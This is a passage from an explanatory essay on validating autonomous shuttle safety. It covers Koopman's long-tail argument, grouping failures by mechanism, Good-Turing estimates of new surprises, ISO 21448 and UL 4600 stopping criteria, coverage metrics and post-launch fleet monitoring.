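| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Seen in a billion miles of testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing all those seen | Far more, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second world, engineers fix about a thousand problems and the vehicle is 1% better. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that each event is too rare to matter alone, but together the many rare events keep the failure rate high.

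Surprises can come from ordinary objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Any decent data set contains all three objects, but the right response depends on how they are combined, and the possible combinations are practically endless. Koopman adds that retraining on a known problem may not fix it, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses.

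### A short list of mechanisms

A few mechanisms can produce an endless variety of situations. Low sun can reach the camera directly or reflect off a wet road, a shop window or a polished tanker. A list of such situations could grow from these four to four hundred, but in each one the sun washes out part of the image. A shuttle that detects washed-out areas and slows down could handle all of them, including ones nobody has listed.

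In *Diagnosing the long tail*, Mobileye says its software looks for a shared cause behind individual failures, such as low contrast, partial visibility or an unusual shape. The software then searches the data for other scenes that would confirm or refute that cause. Tech Brew (2026) reports a related argument that a system which learns how people behave needs far less data than one that memorises cases.

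The reply is strongest for data feeds, where the list of message faults is arguably complete. It is fairly strong for sensors, because light can only be blocked, scattered, bent, added or misread on its way to the software. It is weak for the meaning of a scene. The camera shows both the road worker and the pedestrian clearly, so no optical mechanism distinguishes them. Mechanisms also combine, and 20 of them make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A list of mechanisms will therefore probably work well for the conditions in the shuttle's six attributes, but it won't cover everything the shuttle has to recognize.

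A team can collect evidence on which view fits its own vehicle by counting the kinds of surprise it has seen only once. Koopman's two worlds both produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. Almost no kind appears only once in the first world, but about 990 kinds do in the second. Dividing 990 by 1,000 gives the Good-Turing estimate for the second world, a 99% chance that the next surprise will be a new kind.

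The team can then group the same failures by mechanism and count again. Suppose 150 of 200 failures are one of a kind when grouped by situation, but only two are when grouped by mechanism. The estimate falls from 75% to 1%, which supports the short list. But the team could get a similar drop by calling everything a "perception error", so it has to check that the groups are real. If it fixes glare off wet roads and performance also improves on held-back recordings of glare off windows, the two share a mechanism that matters. If each fix helps only the situation that prompted it, Koopman's argument is the better guide.

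### When may a team stop?

Standards don't require a complete list. ISO 21448 allows some scenarios to remain in the unknown hazardous area of its grid. The team sets criteria for acceptable risk, chooses validation targets such as a number of hours driven without a hazardous event, and argues that the remaining risk is reasonable. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, doesn't set a mileage either. It calls for a safety case that addresses a list of topics, and for indicators that show when a claim in the case is false.

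The team still has to make the hardest decision, which is when its list covers enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners described ways to keep extending their scenario collections but reported no established method for deciding this.

A team that stops looking when new conditions stop appearing may still have an incomplete list. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman accepts the rate of surprises as a measure of progress, but warns that a million miles without one means only that further driving has become a poor way to find new cases. The team then needs another plan for the rest. He considers finding most cases good enough for a system that backs up a human driver, since catching nine mistakes out of ten still helps, but the shuttle has no human driver.

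An operator can make the decision more concrete by multiplying the chance of a new condition by the chance that it does harm. Suppose 0.1% of drives bring a new condition and 1 in 100 of those injures someone. At 50 drives a day, the operator would meet about 18 new conditions a year and injure someone every five and a half years, which few towns would accept. Searching lowers the chance of meeting a new condition, but slowly. It takes about 3,000 drives without a new condition to support an estimate of 0.1%, and 6,000 to support 0.05%. Making the shuttle slow down whenever its input looks unfamiliar lowers the chance of harm, and may well take less work than more searching once the search has mostly stopped finding new conditions.

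### Reopening the list

The list should keep growing after launch, because a fleet in service soon drives more than the test vehicles did. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that operators monitor unusual situations and respond to near misses before a similar case causes a loss. If a shuttle brakes late because of a film of grease over a sensor and nobody is hurt, the operator can still learn about the grease, provided that somebody looks at the recording. Simon Burton, a vehicle safety engineer, recommends reconstructing unexpected scenes in simulation and varying the conditions to find the system's limits.

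Adding an entry to the list can lower the coverage score. Suppose the recordings cover all 135 pairs of values from the shuttle's six attributes, and the operator then adds "camera alignment" with three values, which raises the total to 189 pairs. If the camera was always aligned, the recordings cover 153 of them, and coverage drops from 100% to 81% although no data have been lost. A company that rewards its engineers for a high score would discourage them from adding the entry.

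New software also weakens old evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black object to taking credit for test miles driven before a safety-relevant change, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that changes in the surroundings can invalidate earlier experience. A count of failure kinds, like the one Li and colleagues use, should therefore start again after a major update. A count of conditions can continue, because a software update doesn't change whether lorries throw up mud, but it needs revision when the shuttle moves to another town.

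If a storm triggers the same fault in thirty shuttles within an hour, engineers have no time to fix it between the first incident and the last. The operator therefore needs a way to stop or slow the whole fleet at once, and a rule for who may do so before anyone knows the cause.
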